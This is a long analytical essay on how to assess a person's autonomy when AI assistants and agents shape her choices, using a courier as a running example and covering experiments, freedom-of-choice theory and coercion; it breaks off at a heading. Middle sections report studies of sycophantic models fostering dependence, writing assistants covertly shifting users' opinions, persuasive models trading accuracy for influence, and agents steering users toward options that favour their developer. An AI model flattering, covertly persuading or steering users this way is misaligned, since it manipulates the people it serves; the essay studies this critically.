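Experiments can test felt choice more directly, because the researcher controls what the system allows. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos of the drone in trouble, such as from strong winds or a low battery, and had seven seconds after each to pick a remedy. The screen always listed six actions. Some participants had all six available, while for others a simulated AI system had greyed out all but four, two or one.

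People with one available action felt less autonomous than people with two, four or six, and people with two felt about as autonomous as people with six. After the first video, the two-option group rated its autonomy about 0.3 points higher than the one-option group on a seven-point scale. The gap grew to about one point by the fifth video, then narrowed to half a point by the tenth, which the researchers had rigged so that every action ended in a crash. The six-option group's lead over the one-option group roughly doubled by the fifth video and stayed at that level. The one-option group also found the work less meaningful but didn't enjoy it any less.

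That group saved more drones, but only because the researchers made its single option the right one in the first nine videos. A real system would sometimes give its overseer only a wrong option. Among those who had a choice, people who felt more autonomous made better decisions. Faas and colleagues take this as a reason to care about motivation, though it is just as likely that doing well made people feel more in charge.

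The two-option result matters most for an assessor. The system had removed two-thirds of the actions, and people hardly minded as long as they could still choose between the remaining two. A person's sense of choosing seems to depend much more on whether she makes the final choice than on who narrowed the options. With fewer than 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between two options and six, so it doesn't show that narrowing the options had no effect.

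Faas and colleagues review other workplace studies with similar findings. Trainees on an assembly task felt less autonomous when a system made every decision for them. People whose AI support was always on felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could choose each time whether to see it. At one company, loan officers did little except enter applicants' details and announce the system's decision. They began to adjust the details to get the decisions they wanted, so workers can apparently mind losing the final say enough to take it back secretly.

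More recent experiments have studied writing rather than picking actions. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) compared three ways of producing a 1,000-word creative piece with an AI system. In one, the system came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited, and the person mainly accepted or rejected the results. This saved hardly any time compared with the other two designs, and the writing was worse, the pieces were more alike and the people were less satisfied. Participants could accept or reject at each step, and the drone result suggests that two options should be enough for felt autonomy. Their lower satisfaction does not necessarily contradict that result, because satisfaction is not the same as felt autonomy and a writer may expect more say than a drone overseer does.

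The effect may also outlast the help. In four experiments with about 3,500 participants, published in *Scientific Reports*, Yukun Liu and colleagues had some people use ChatGPT for a first task, such as a performance review, and then do a second without it. Braun (2025) reports in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that these people's intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. The researchers suggest that people who did not feel fully in charge of what they produced lost their connection to the work. The courier's score on the Relative Autonomy Index could therefore fall after a week of letting a chatbot write her messages, even on days when she wrote them herself. Because the experiments used back-to-back tasks, they can't show whether such a drop lasts beyond the next task.

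### When an agent makes the choice

An AI *agent* acts for its user, for instance by booking a restaurant that an assistant would only suggest. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) asked whether such agents would make people's choices more like everyone else's, or less varied over time.

Their first study used old records from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, the researchers drew pairs of pages the user already followed, such as Beyoncé and a page about grilling, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick one from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed, and a short character sketch that GPT-4o had written from their status updates. The researchers compared the agents' picks with random picks from each pair. Users didn't delegate any choices,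 and the agents could choose only pages the users already liked, so the study isolates which of a person's existing tastes a model tends to favour.

The second study was closer to real delegation. On mock streaming and shopping sites, 348 people each chose at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from lists of 150. Agents running on a newer OpenAI model then chose the same number of items for each person. This time the personalised agent used a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, and the researchers compared its choices with the person's own.

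*Distinctiveness* here means choosing less popular things. *Topical diversity* measures how evenly choices spread over categories:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

where pᵢ is the share of choices in category i, and k is the number of categories. Someone who divides her choices equally between two of four categories scores 0.5, and someone who spreads them evenly over all four scores 1. *Psychological diversity* measures how different the chosen items are in the kinds of people or content associated with them. The table gives each agent's difference from the comparison in standard deviations.

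| Measure | Generic agent, Facebook pages | Personalised agent, Facebook pages | Generic agent, films, books and podcasts | Personalised agent, films, books and podcasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity | −0.21 | −0.31 | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Psychological diversity | +0.12 | −0.09 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Matz and colleagues call the result a flattening of human experience, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. An agent with no information about its user favours popular things, overwhelmingly so in the second study. But personalised agents made people's choices slightly less distinctive in one study and much more distinctive in the other. The most consistent drawback of personalisation is a slightly narrower range of choices.

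People who chose unusual or varied items were, in general, no more likely to get unusual or varied selections from their personalised agents. So an agent can match a population's average adventurousness without reflecting which people are more adventurous. Agents did better when they had seen a person's actual choices in the same field, such as her other films, but they also narrowed her range more.

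None of these metrics measures autonomy. A courier who lets an agent pick a popular film when she is tired may be getting what she wants. The researchers did not ask people whether they would have endorsed the agents' selections or felt that the choices were theirs, and one evening's list cannot show whether people's tastes would change after a year of accepting such lists. An assessor could test for endorsement by showing the courier her agent's last twenty choices beside the options it passed over and counting how many she would reverse.

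### Influence that goes unnoticed

People can at least see an agent, but older research on design shows that an influence can work without changing their sense of choosing. A *default* is the option that takes effect when a person does nothing, and people tend to keep it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a form about the medical care they would want at the end of life, with one answer already selected. Telling them about the default and why it was there did little to weaken its effect. Disclosure alone may therefore not undo a default's influence, although people who keep a default after a warning have at least had the chance to object.

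Ranking affects what people look at more reliably than what they finally choose. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Raluca Ursu studied customers of the travel site Expedia who were shown hotels in random order. Hotels in higher positions got more clicks, but people who clicked on them were no more likely to book. Matz and colleagues sorted their films, books and podcasts at random for some participants and by ChatGPT's recommendation for others. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied people's selections were. But each list had only 150 items, all in plain view and easy to search, so the result may not apply to an endless social media feed.

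Researchers now audit feeds with AI agents that simulate users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), each agent had a persona and responded to a stream of tweets by following, liking, reading replies or ignoring, with instructions to engage with at least one in five. This is an inexpensive way to learn what a ranking system shows different kinds of people, but researchers can't use it to learn how the stream affects them, because each persona's tastes stay as the researchers wrote them.

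Assistants add influences that a list does not have. One is flattery, which Sharma and colleagues found to be the main source of reality distortion potential. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found by experiment that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship and trusted that model more than a franker one. Another influence is suggested wording. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions these participants expressed in their posts and in a later survey, and many had not noticed that its suggestions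 favoured one side.

A third influence is open argument, and AI systems have become very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems changed people's minds more than laypeople, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers or world championship debaters did. The experts had picked their topics, researched them in advance and practised for hours, and some stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

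The AI's advantage came from producing more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, coached experts matched it. This matters for autonomy because giving someone relevant facts is the most respectful way to change her mind. A person who donates after learning what a charity does has acted on her own values with better knowledge. But this defence of AI persuasion holds only if the facts are true. An earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A listener who receives twenty claims in a minute cannot check them, yet she will probably feel well informed.

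*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why a company would steer people against their interests even though they can leave when they are disappointed. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price. Each product is good or bad, and she cannot tell which at first. Bad products eventually reveal a fault, but some are "glossy", meaning that attractive features hide the fault for a while.

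The user learns sensibly from experience. Suppose that half of all products are good, and that 80% of bad ones, counting glossy and plain together, show their fault within a month. After a faultless month, the chance that her product is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83%, so she is more confident than before and will pay more.

Her reasoning is correct as long as the platform knows no more than she does about which products are glossy. But AI lets a platform with data on many similar customers predict how long each product's gloss will last. If it offers her a bad product whose gloss lasts a year, her faultless month is no evidence of the product's quality. She still moves to 83% because she overlooks that the platform chose the product knowing more than she does.

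The platform's incentive to exploit the mistake depends on how long gloss lasts. When it wears off quickly, a bad product would soon disappoint her and reduce the platform's later sales, so the platform uses what it knows to steer her to good products, and AI leaves her better off. When gloss lasts a long time, the platform earns more from glossy bad products, and she is worse off. Adding products makes this worse because the platform has more glossy bad ones to choose from. She can have a growing range of products, buy whatever she wants and clearly feel that she is choosing, but still do worse each year.

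The result depends on the user not accounting for what the platform knows. A user who understood how the platform selects products would be suspicious of the offer itself, and the manipulation would be much less effective. Experienced shoppers learn some of this. The model is also theoretical and includes no estimate of how often platforms are in the harmful case. It still gives a reason to look at products whose drawbacks appear late. Flattering advice fits that description fairly well, because the pleasure is immediate and the damage to a friendship comes months later. The thumbs ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed were given before most such harms could appear.

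The model applies to an assistant only if the company behind it gains from steering the user. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that today's platform companies are likely to shape the market for agents, because they already have the users, the data and the means to build the supporting infrastructure. A retailer has reasons to make its shopping agent favor glossy products, and those reasons would not apply to an agent that works only for the buyer.

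### Help, and deference by choice

The same tools can also increase autonomy. The courier might ask an assistant to explain her platform's terms, list the training grants open to her, and draft a complaint that expresses what she means better than she could. Each helps her see her situation accurately or act on values she already has, which is what Sharma and colleagues mean by empowerment. They expect assistants to greatly empower people in many cases, but they did not measure how often, so their rates cover only losses of autonomy.

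Some evidence suggests that AI assistants make people feel more in control. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. People reported benefits mainly in getting tasks done, finding information and learning, and much less in their social and emotional lives. Those who felt able to shape what the AI produced also felt more in control of the experience and reported larger gains in what they could do. These are all self-reports, so confident people may just give high answers to all such questions.

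Studies of students also tend to find that AI increases motivation. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites work in which AI support raised autonomous motivation among people learning to program. It also cites a study in which Chinese university students became more motivated after using Duolingo and related tools for eight weeks, apparently because they felt more in control and less anxious. Liu and colleagues found a drop in motivation instead, but the tasks differed. A language tutor makes the student do the exercise, while ChatGPT did much of the office workers' writing for them. According to the review *Generative AI and student motivation*, most research on students relies on questionnaires, and few studies examine why students start using AI. The results therefore rarely separate students who find it interesting from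 those who use it because everyone else does.

Letting someone else decide can itself be an autonomous choice. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, economists who analyse markets with AI agents, treat delegation as an ordinary trade-off in which a user accepts a somewhat worse decision in return for less effort. On this view, a courier who lets an app plan her route has used her own judgement in choosing to leave that decision to the app. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself. Patients defer to doctors, and some adults willingly enter relationships in which another person has authority. Losing a skill does not always reduce autonomy either, and few people regret that satellite navigation has replaced finding one's way by the stars.

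On their account, deference goes wrong when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person's own values, and the danger is greater when she has not given informed consent. Two of their other observations make consent harder to presume. Users who treated the assistant as an authority, or had become attached to it, were more likely to show signs of actual harm. Some of the heaviest users also said they could no longer make small decisions without it, such as whether to shower or eat first. Someone who delegates her diary is exercising choice if she can take it back tomorrow, but once she feels unable to, an assessor can infer little about her current autonomy from her original decision to delegate.

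The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the loss of human autonomy as an emerging risk. It cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage *automation bias*, which means accepting a system's output without enough scrutiny. Unlike a skill such as navigating by the stars, critical thinking is something people need to judge whether the other tasks they delegate are going well.

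### Using AI to keep up

The philosopher Philipp Koralus doubts that people will have much choice about delegating to AI. In a keynote lecture at the University of Oxford, he described a dilemma between losing agency, the ability to take effective means to one's ends, and losing autonomy, which requires that the judgement behind those ends be one's own. He expects people to use AI more and more to stay competitive. They gain the most when they give it broad goals and let it propose the alternatives, since managing it step by step wastes much of what it can do. But the higher the level at which AI enters their thinking, the less clear it is that the resulting judgement is their own. He calls the end result "autocomplete for life". People who refuse to delegate keep their own judgement but lose much of their ability to act on it.

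The argument works only if both halves are true. The first is an empirical claim about productivity. The writing experiment by Hosanagar and Ahn counts against it in one case, because the people who handed the most work to AI got worse results and saved little time. That may change as systems improve. The second half assumes that a judgement is no longer one's own when AI supplies the ideas behind it. But people have always taken ideas from teachers, friends and books and still thought for themselves, and a conviction taken from someone else can pass Christman's test.

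Koralus accepts that point and bases his remedy on it. In a good philosophical discussion, another person's questions can change someone's mind, and the new view is still her own. He wants AI to work this way. He argues that a philosopher differs from a sophist in trying to find the truth, not in asking a particular sequence of questions, and he wonders whether an AI system would need some autonomy of its own to seek the truth. If he is right, reading a transcript is not enough to determine whether an assistant respected its user's autonomy, because a sophist could have produced the same transcript.

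An assessor can still examine the person's reasoning after the conversation. A week after the courier has discussed with a chatbot whether to leave her job, the assessor can ask her to explain her decision without looking at the chat, and then to read the best case for the opposite decision. If she can give her reasons and answer that case, or changes her mind for reasons she can state, the judgement is probably hers. If she can say only that the assistant thought it was a good idea, her sense of having chosen deserves less weight, however satisfied she is with the advice.

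## How to measure the options a person has

Even if the courier's decision to keep riding is her own, an assessor still has to find out what else she could have done. Listing her alternatives is only a start, because people with equally long lists can have very different amounts of freedom. Economists have proposed several ways to score such lists, and the cases where the scores go wrong are a good guide to what an assessor should record.

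### The value of the best option

In standard welfare economics, a set of options is worth as much as the best option in it. Suppose the courier rates riding at 6 out of 10, a warehouse job at 4 and a call centre job at 3. Her option set is worth 6. If the warehouse and the call centre both close, it is still worth 6, because riding is still her best option. Sen (1987) points out in *Freedom of Choice* that, on this measure, a consumer who loses every option except the one she would have chosen counts as no worse off.

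Economists reason this way because they usually treat options as means to an end. If the life a person actually lives stays the same, they see no loss when her other options disappear. That is about right for brands of washing powder but less convincing for jobs, partly because the rule assumes that she already knows what she will want. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that her knee gives out next year, which would make riding worth 0 to her and leave the warehouse worth 4. If riding is her only option, her expected value is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Adding the warehouse raises it to 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6, so the job she doesn't want today is worth 0.8 to her. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of the mathematics of comparing option sets, credits this argument from flexibility to the economists David Kreps and Kenneth Arrow.

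Flexibility is still a kind of insurance, and some writers value choice for its own sake. Sen notes that the left and the right are each divided over whether choice matters in itself or for its results. Milton Friedman defended free choice mainly because it is productive, and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner also justified it by its results. James Buchanan, on the right, and Karl Marx thought it mattered in itself. If they are correct, a measure of freedom has to count options that a person will never take.

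### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank option sets purely by the freedom they offer. Write A ≽ B when A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B when it offers more, and A ~ B when they offer the same. Pattanaik and Xu proposed three axioms:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: {x} ~ {y} for any two options. Someone with a single option has no choice, whatever that option is.
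- *Strict monotonicity*: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- *Independence*: if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets does not change how they compare.

Only one transitive ranking (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C) satisfies all three conditions, although each condition looks harmless. Under that ranking, a set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of equal size tie.

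To see why, take two pairs, {a, b} and {c, d}. Single options tie, so {a} ~ {c}, and adding b to both gives {a, b} ~ {c, b}. Similarly, {b} ~ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {d, c}. By transitivity, {a, b} ~ {c, d}. Swapping one option at a time in this way shows that any two sets of the same size tie. Also, {a, b} ≻ {a}, so adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. Since all pairs tie, every set of three ranks above every pair, and the same steps work for larger sets.

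Measuring a person's options by counting them gives results that are hard to accept. Suppose one courier could train as a nurse on a full grant, repair bicycles or run the dispatch desk. Another could beg, clear asbestos without a mask or gut fish at night for less than her rent. Both get the same score, and the second courier scores higher if she can also clear asbestos at another site. A third courier whose three options are delivery apps offering the same work at the same pay would score the same as the first.

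Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought the rule naive. Their theorem is most useful for showing where the rule goes wrong, since anyone who rejects counting has to reject at least one of the theorem's assumptions. The fish and asbestos case is a reason to reject indifference between no-choice situations, because being able only to nurse is better than being able only to beg. The near-duplicates are a reason to reject independence. A delivery app alone and a warehouse job alone may offer equally little choice, but adding a second delivery app gives a real alternative only to the person who had the warehouse job.

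The count also depends on how someone writes the list. "Riding" can be listed as one option or split into two, "riding on Monday" and "riding on Tuesday". A shopper who can buy any quantity of flour has infinitely many options. For such cases, Pattanaik and Xu later proposed measuring the volume of the set of options.

### Weighing quality and difference

Sen objects to measuring freedom by counting options. He imagines two cases in which he has only one way to get home from the office. In the first he must hop on one leg, and in the second he must walk normally. By that measure he is equally free in both cases, which he thinks is absurd because he would much rather walk. He concludes that nobody can judge how much effective freedom a set of options offers without considering preferences.

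If those preferences are the person's own, the measure has the problem of adaptive preferences. By this measure, a courier who came to despise nursing would lose nothing when the nursing course closed. In 1982 the economists Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed using the preferences that reasonable people might have in the person's position. An option is *significant* if at least one such person would choose it over everything else in the set. Adding an option should increase freedom if the option is significant and leave it unchanged otherwise.

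Jones and Sugden then proved that these two principles contradict indifference between no-choice situations. Every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, so adding walking to {hop} increases freedom, and {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Situations with only one option offer equal freedom, so {hop} ~ {walk}. Adding hopping to {walk} doesn't increase freedom, so {walk} ~ {walk, hop}. Together, these rankings imply that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself. Sugden later suggested that the principles conflict because an option that is obviously better than the rest improves what a person can get but can also leave her with nothing to think about. A single score can't measure both the quality of her options and how much deciding she has to do.

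Pattanaik and Xu went on to propose a rule that uses reasonable preferences to compare two sets. It drops any option that no reasonable person would pick from its own set, and any option for which every reasonable person could find something better in the other set. Then it counts what remains. Here is how several rules score the three couriers, with invented ratings for the best option:

| Options | Number | Best option, out of 10 | Left after comparison with the first set | Distinct kinds |
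|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing course, bicycle repair, dispatch desk | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Gutting fish, clearing asbestos, begging | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Three similar delivery apps | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The comparison rule removes the bad jobs but still counts all three apps, because some reasonable people would rather ride than do anything in the first set and would be equally happy with any of the apps. Grouping similar options would count the apps as one but leave the bad jobs in, so an assessor needs both adjustments. These require judgements about which preferences are reasonable and how similar two jobs must be to count as one. The economist James Foster studied a more cautious rule, under which one set offers at least as much as another if every person in a reference group could do at least as well from it. This rule often can't rank two sets, but the rankings it does give are easier to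 defend, particularly if the reference group consists of other couriers rather than people the assessor knows.

### What a person can do with what she has

All these rules assume that the assessor already knows what kind of options to measure. In Sen's capability approach, the options are ways of living. A person's *functionings* are the things she manages to do or be, such as being well fed, moving about freely or taking part in public life. Her *capability* is the range of combinations of functionings she could achieve. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

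Sen prefers capability to income or possessions as a measure because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, they may differ greatly in how well they can get around. A person with a fast metabolism needs more food, and so more money, to be as well nourished as others. Sen also prefers capability to happiness because he distrusts contentment as a guide, as in the case of the Bengal widows.

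A country's income can be a poor guide to how long its people live. Sen compares countries in 1984, when South Africa had an income per head of $2,340 and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years. Life expectancy is strictly an achievement, not a freedom, but Sen uses it as a sign of freedom because nearly everyone who can live longer does. By the same reasoning, an assessor can infer from widespread hunger in a town that people there can't get enough food. But a lack of nurses among a group of couriers doesn't show that none of them could train as nurses, because many people would turn down nursing even if they could do it.

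The capability approach doesn't settle how much each capability counts. Nussbaum's list sets some minimum requirements, while Sen leaves the weights to public discussion. His critics reasonably complain that this makes the approach hard to apply. The problem matters less when assessing one person's options, because an assessor can report, without combining the two, that the courier could afford to retrain but not to move house.

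### Opportunity and process

Sen also distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The *opportunity* aspect is whether a person can get what she has reason to value. The *process* aspect is whether she decides for herself and whether others interfere. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he imagines Kim, who plans to spend Sunday at home. If thugs drag Kim out and dump him in a gutter, they damage both aspects. If they order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him for leaving, he still spends the day where he wanted to, but they clearly damage the process aspect.

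Whether the order also reduces Kim's opportunities depends on how broadly we describe them. If we count only where he ends up, as the best-option rule does, he has lost nothing. Sen thinks it is better to also count how he comes to be there, in which case Kim has lost the opportunity to *freely choose* to stay at home.

The reason an option is missing also matters. *Ranking Sets of Objects* gives the example of a man who cannot become a professional footballer, either because he has a physical disability or because the state bans black people from playing. His options are the same in both cases, but the ban plausibly takes away more of his freedom. An assessor who records only which careers are open to him will miss this difference.

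### Getting what one would have chosen

A person has *control* over something when she makes the decision herself. She has *effective power* over it when things turn out as she would have chosen, whoever makes the decision. Sen drew this distinction in *Liberty as Control* (1982) and in his Dewey Lectures, *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), arguing against theories that identify liberty with control. In one of his examples, an unconscious patient would refuse a certain treatment. The doctors withhold it because the patient would want them to, though they think this lowers the chance of recovery. The patient doesn't make the decision, but Sen holds that the doctors have served the patient's liberty. He adds that police who prevent muggings give people safety that they would choose but could not easily secure themselves.

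The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen's talk of capability implied an "athletic" ideal, in which people achieve a good life by their own effort. Sen's answer is effective power, which a person can have even when others do all the work. But this raises the opposite worry, that Sen counts people as free too readily. According to Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001), Cohen also objected that Sen sometimes finds freedom where people merely happen to get what they want.

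Pettit replies that a person has effective power over a result only if it comes about *because* she prefers it, and would have been different if she had preferred otherwise. A prisoner who likes his cell fails this test, so the test avoids the defect Berlin found in his own definition of freedom.

Pettit adds a third condition, which rules out domination. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, on a whim, gives his poor subjects excellent food, teachers and medical care. The ruler doesn't mind if they decline, but the offer lasts only while he feels generous. Pettit concludes that the subjects have good prospects without the corresponding capabilities.

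Sen disagrees with that conclusion. In *The Idea of Justice*, he compares three situations for a disabled woman who cannot leave home without help: nobody helps her, kind volunteers always help her, or she pays servants who must obey her. Sen says that the volunteers give her the capability to go out, just as the servants do. He treats her dependence on goodwill as a real but separate defect, because a theory that counts only independence would miss how much better off she is with volunteers than with nobody. His approach is better for an assessor because it records both that she can go out and that she can do so only while the volunteers are willing. A single verdict of "unfree" would hide the first fact.

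### An agent that chooses as its owner would

Suppose the courier gets an AI agent that books her shifts, buys her food and negotiates her rent. It always does exactly what she would have done with the same information and enough time. Real agents make mistakes that worsen their owners' results, but imagining a perfect one lets us ask whether control matters when the results are the same.

She loses nothing under the best-option rule and keeps her effective power under Sen's test. She may even gain some, because the agent can read four hundred flat listings while she sleeps, making flats she would never have found into real options. For someone who can't use a phone or a website, this could make it possible to live alone instead of relying on relatives. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe the usual arrangement, in which a person supplies a goal and some constraints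 and the system works out the means. A driverless taxi would be little use if passengers had to specify every turn. They note that the more a system does independently, the less its user controls or oversees.

Pettit's conditions show why an agent's flawless record can be misleading. If the agent picks the most popular flat and the courier has popular tastes, she gets what she wants by luck. If it searches only the sites that pay its developer, it follows her preferences only while what she wants happens to be on those sites. Even if the agent would follow any preference she had, the developer may be able to change or withdraw it at will. She is then in the same position as the ruler's subjects, however honest the developer has been so far.

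She can avoid these problems without approving each choice. Pettit describes *virtual* control, in which a person leaves an arrangement alone as long as it suits her and steps in when it doesn't. This takes less work than active control, but she has to be able to notice when the agent departs from her wishes and do something about it. If she stops checking, she depends entirely on the agent behaving well.

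Even if she does look and nothing is wrong, several philosophers would say she has lost something. John Stuart Mill thought choosing develops a person's faculties, and an agent that negotiates for her deprives her of that practice. Sugden limits this argument to significant choices, since picking a sound apple over a rotten one doesn't exercise a person's judgement. Robert Nozick thought people give their lives meaning by shaping them to an overall plan. She can still do this if she sets the plan and the agent carries it out, but not if the agent infers a plan from her past behaviour and she never considers it.

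In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), T. M. Scanlon points out that some choices matter because of what they express. A courier's agent may buy her sister the same birthday present the courier would have picked, but her sister will think differently of it if she finds out that the agent chose it. Scanlon also notes that people want to make certain choices themselves because having someone else make them would suggest that they are not competent. That concern is weaker when the courier has decided to delegate than when, say, her landlord insists on dealing with her agent.

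Ruth Chang argues that when neither of two careers is better overall, a person can make one of them right for herself by committing to it. If so, there may be no fact about which career the courier would have chosen until she chooses, and even a perfect agent would have no choice of hers to follow. The idea of an agent that does "exactly what she would have done" makes more sense for buying groceries than for deciding whether to leave her partner.

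Ordinary people seem to care about control as well. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz found that most participants valued making a decision themselves beyond what it earned them. The study doesn't show that people are right to want control, and its participants were delegating to other people in a laboratory game. Still, it is evidence against assuming that an owner won't care about having control as long as the results are the same.

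However, Cohen's objection to athleticism still has force, since a life spent deciding everything would be exhausting. On Sen's account, which falls in between, the agent leaves the opportunity aspect of the courier's freedom intact but reduces the process aspect, and how much that matters depends on the choice. *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* treats a person's well-being and her agency as two views of her, neither of which includes the other, so a loss of control can be real even if she is no worse off. Most plausibly, the courier loses almost nothing by handing over her shopping, but a good deal by handing over the choices through which she learns what she wants or shows other people who she is. When an assessor reviews the agent's recent choices with her, it is also worth asking which ones she minds not having made, even if she would reverse none of them.

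### What to record

A record of the courier's options might look like this:

| Option | Cost of taking it | Difference from her present job | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival delivery apps | An afternoon of forms | Almost none | She does |
| Warehouse nights | A month's wait for the first wages | New employer and hours, similar pay | She does, on shifts an agency assigns |
| Nursing course | Three years on a grant below her rent | A different career | She does, if the college gives her the place |
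| Lower rent | A few messages | Same job, but she could afford to work less | Her AI agent, on an account the developer can close |

The first column should include options she says she doesn't want, since her wants may have adapted to her circumstances, and should explain why any obvious option is missing. What she would have to give up for each option should be listed beside it, because a course she could attend only by going hungry is not open to her in the same way as one with a full grant. What she would lose by leaving her present job is a separate question. The two apps should count as one alternative unless their pay or rules really differ.

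Some options are open to any one person but not to everyone at once. If forty couriers apply to the college and it has one place a year, only one of them can get it. The assessor should note the number of places, because otherwise the forty separate records will greatly overstate the couriers' freedom as a group.

When someone else carries out an option for a person, the assessor should also check that the result depends on what she wants. The simplest way is to have her change her mind. For example, she could tell the agent that she now wants a longer lease and would pay more for it, then see whether it negotiates as hard for that as it did for the lower rent.

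## How to tell whether a person can refuse, leave or change the terms

Suppose the platform tells the courier that each delivery will pay 4 instead of 5 from Monday, and that it will close the account of anyone who hasn't accepted by Sunday. She accepts. To tell whether she could have refused, an assessor has to find out what she would have lost by refusing and what allowed the platform to send such a message. A list of the other jobs open to her can't show this, because it would be the same before and after the message.

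### Threats and offers

Most recent philosophy of coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reduces his analysis to six conditions. One party wants to keep another from doing something, and tells her that if she does it, the first party will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to her than not doing it. She finds this credible, she doesn't do the thing, and part of her reason is to make the consequence less likely. The platform's message fits this analysis, because the platform wants to stop her holding out for the old rate and the consequence is that she loses her account.

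Ordinary selling also attaches an unwelcome consequence to refusing, though. If you keep your money, a travel agent won't give you a holiday. Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing what happens to a person who refuses with a baseline, such as what would normally happen to her. A robber is making a threat because he will hurt someone for keeping her wallet, when she would normally come to no harm. The travel agent is making an offer because someone who keeps her money wouldn't normally get a free holiday.

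Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes one day to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

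Other philosophers chose other baselines, and the verdict on the platform's message changes with the choice:

| Baseline | The courier's situation at the baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What she had reason to expect | Riding for 5 a delivery | Threat |
| What the platform owes her | Depends on what fair terms are | Threat if it owes her work at the old rate, otherwise an offer |
| What she would have without the platform's contribution | No account | Offer |
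| What she would have if the platform had not blocked her alternatives | Perhaps a job with a rival app | Coercive if the platform drove out a better rival |

Harry Frankfurt objected to using expectations. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), he thought a merchant who raises his prices is merely making a poorer offer, even though customers are worse off than before. Frankfurt proposed subtracting the proposer's own contribution instead, as in the third row. The fourth row follows David Zimmerman, who imagined a destitute person on an island whose only employer offers a pittance, which is better than nothing. But if the employer has stopped anyone from building boats, Zimmerman would compare the pittance with what the islander could have earned on the mainland, and call the offer coercive.

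Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard book on the subject, uses the moral baseline and adds a second test. A proposal coerces someone only if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Wertheimer developed these tests from the way American courts handle contracts, plea bargains and consent to searches. They work well where the law has already settled what people owe one another, but in the courier's case the two sides disagree about what the platform owes her.

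An assessor can make progress without settling what counts as coercion. A company that sells the only drug that will keep a patient alive may be making an honest offer, but the patient still can't refuse it. Whether the courier could cope with the consequences of refusing depends on her savings and her other work, not on whether she is being coerced. Coercion matters more for deciding whether the platform has wronged her.

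It also helps to look at what the other party can enforce. In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) criticizes philosophers since Nozick for concentrating on the pressure a threat puts on someone's will. Older writers paid more attention to what the coercer could enforce. A prison keeps its inmates partly by punishing escapes and partly with walls, which work however the inmates feel about them. Similarly, a platform that can lock a courier out within seconds has power over her whether or not its messages frighten her.

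### What each side can withhold

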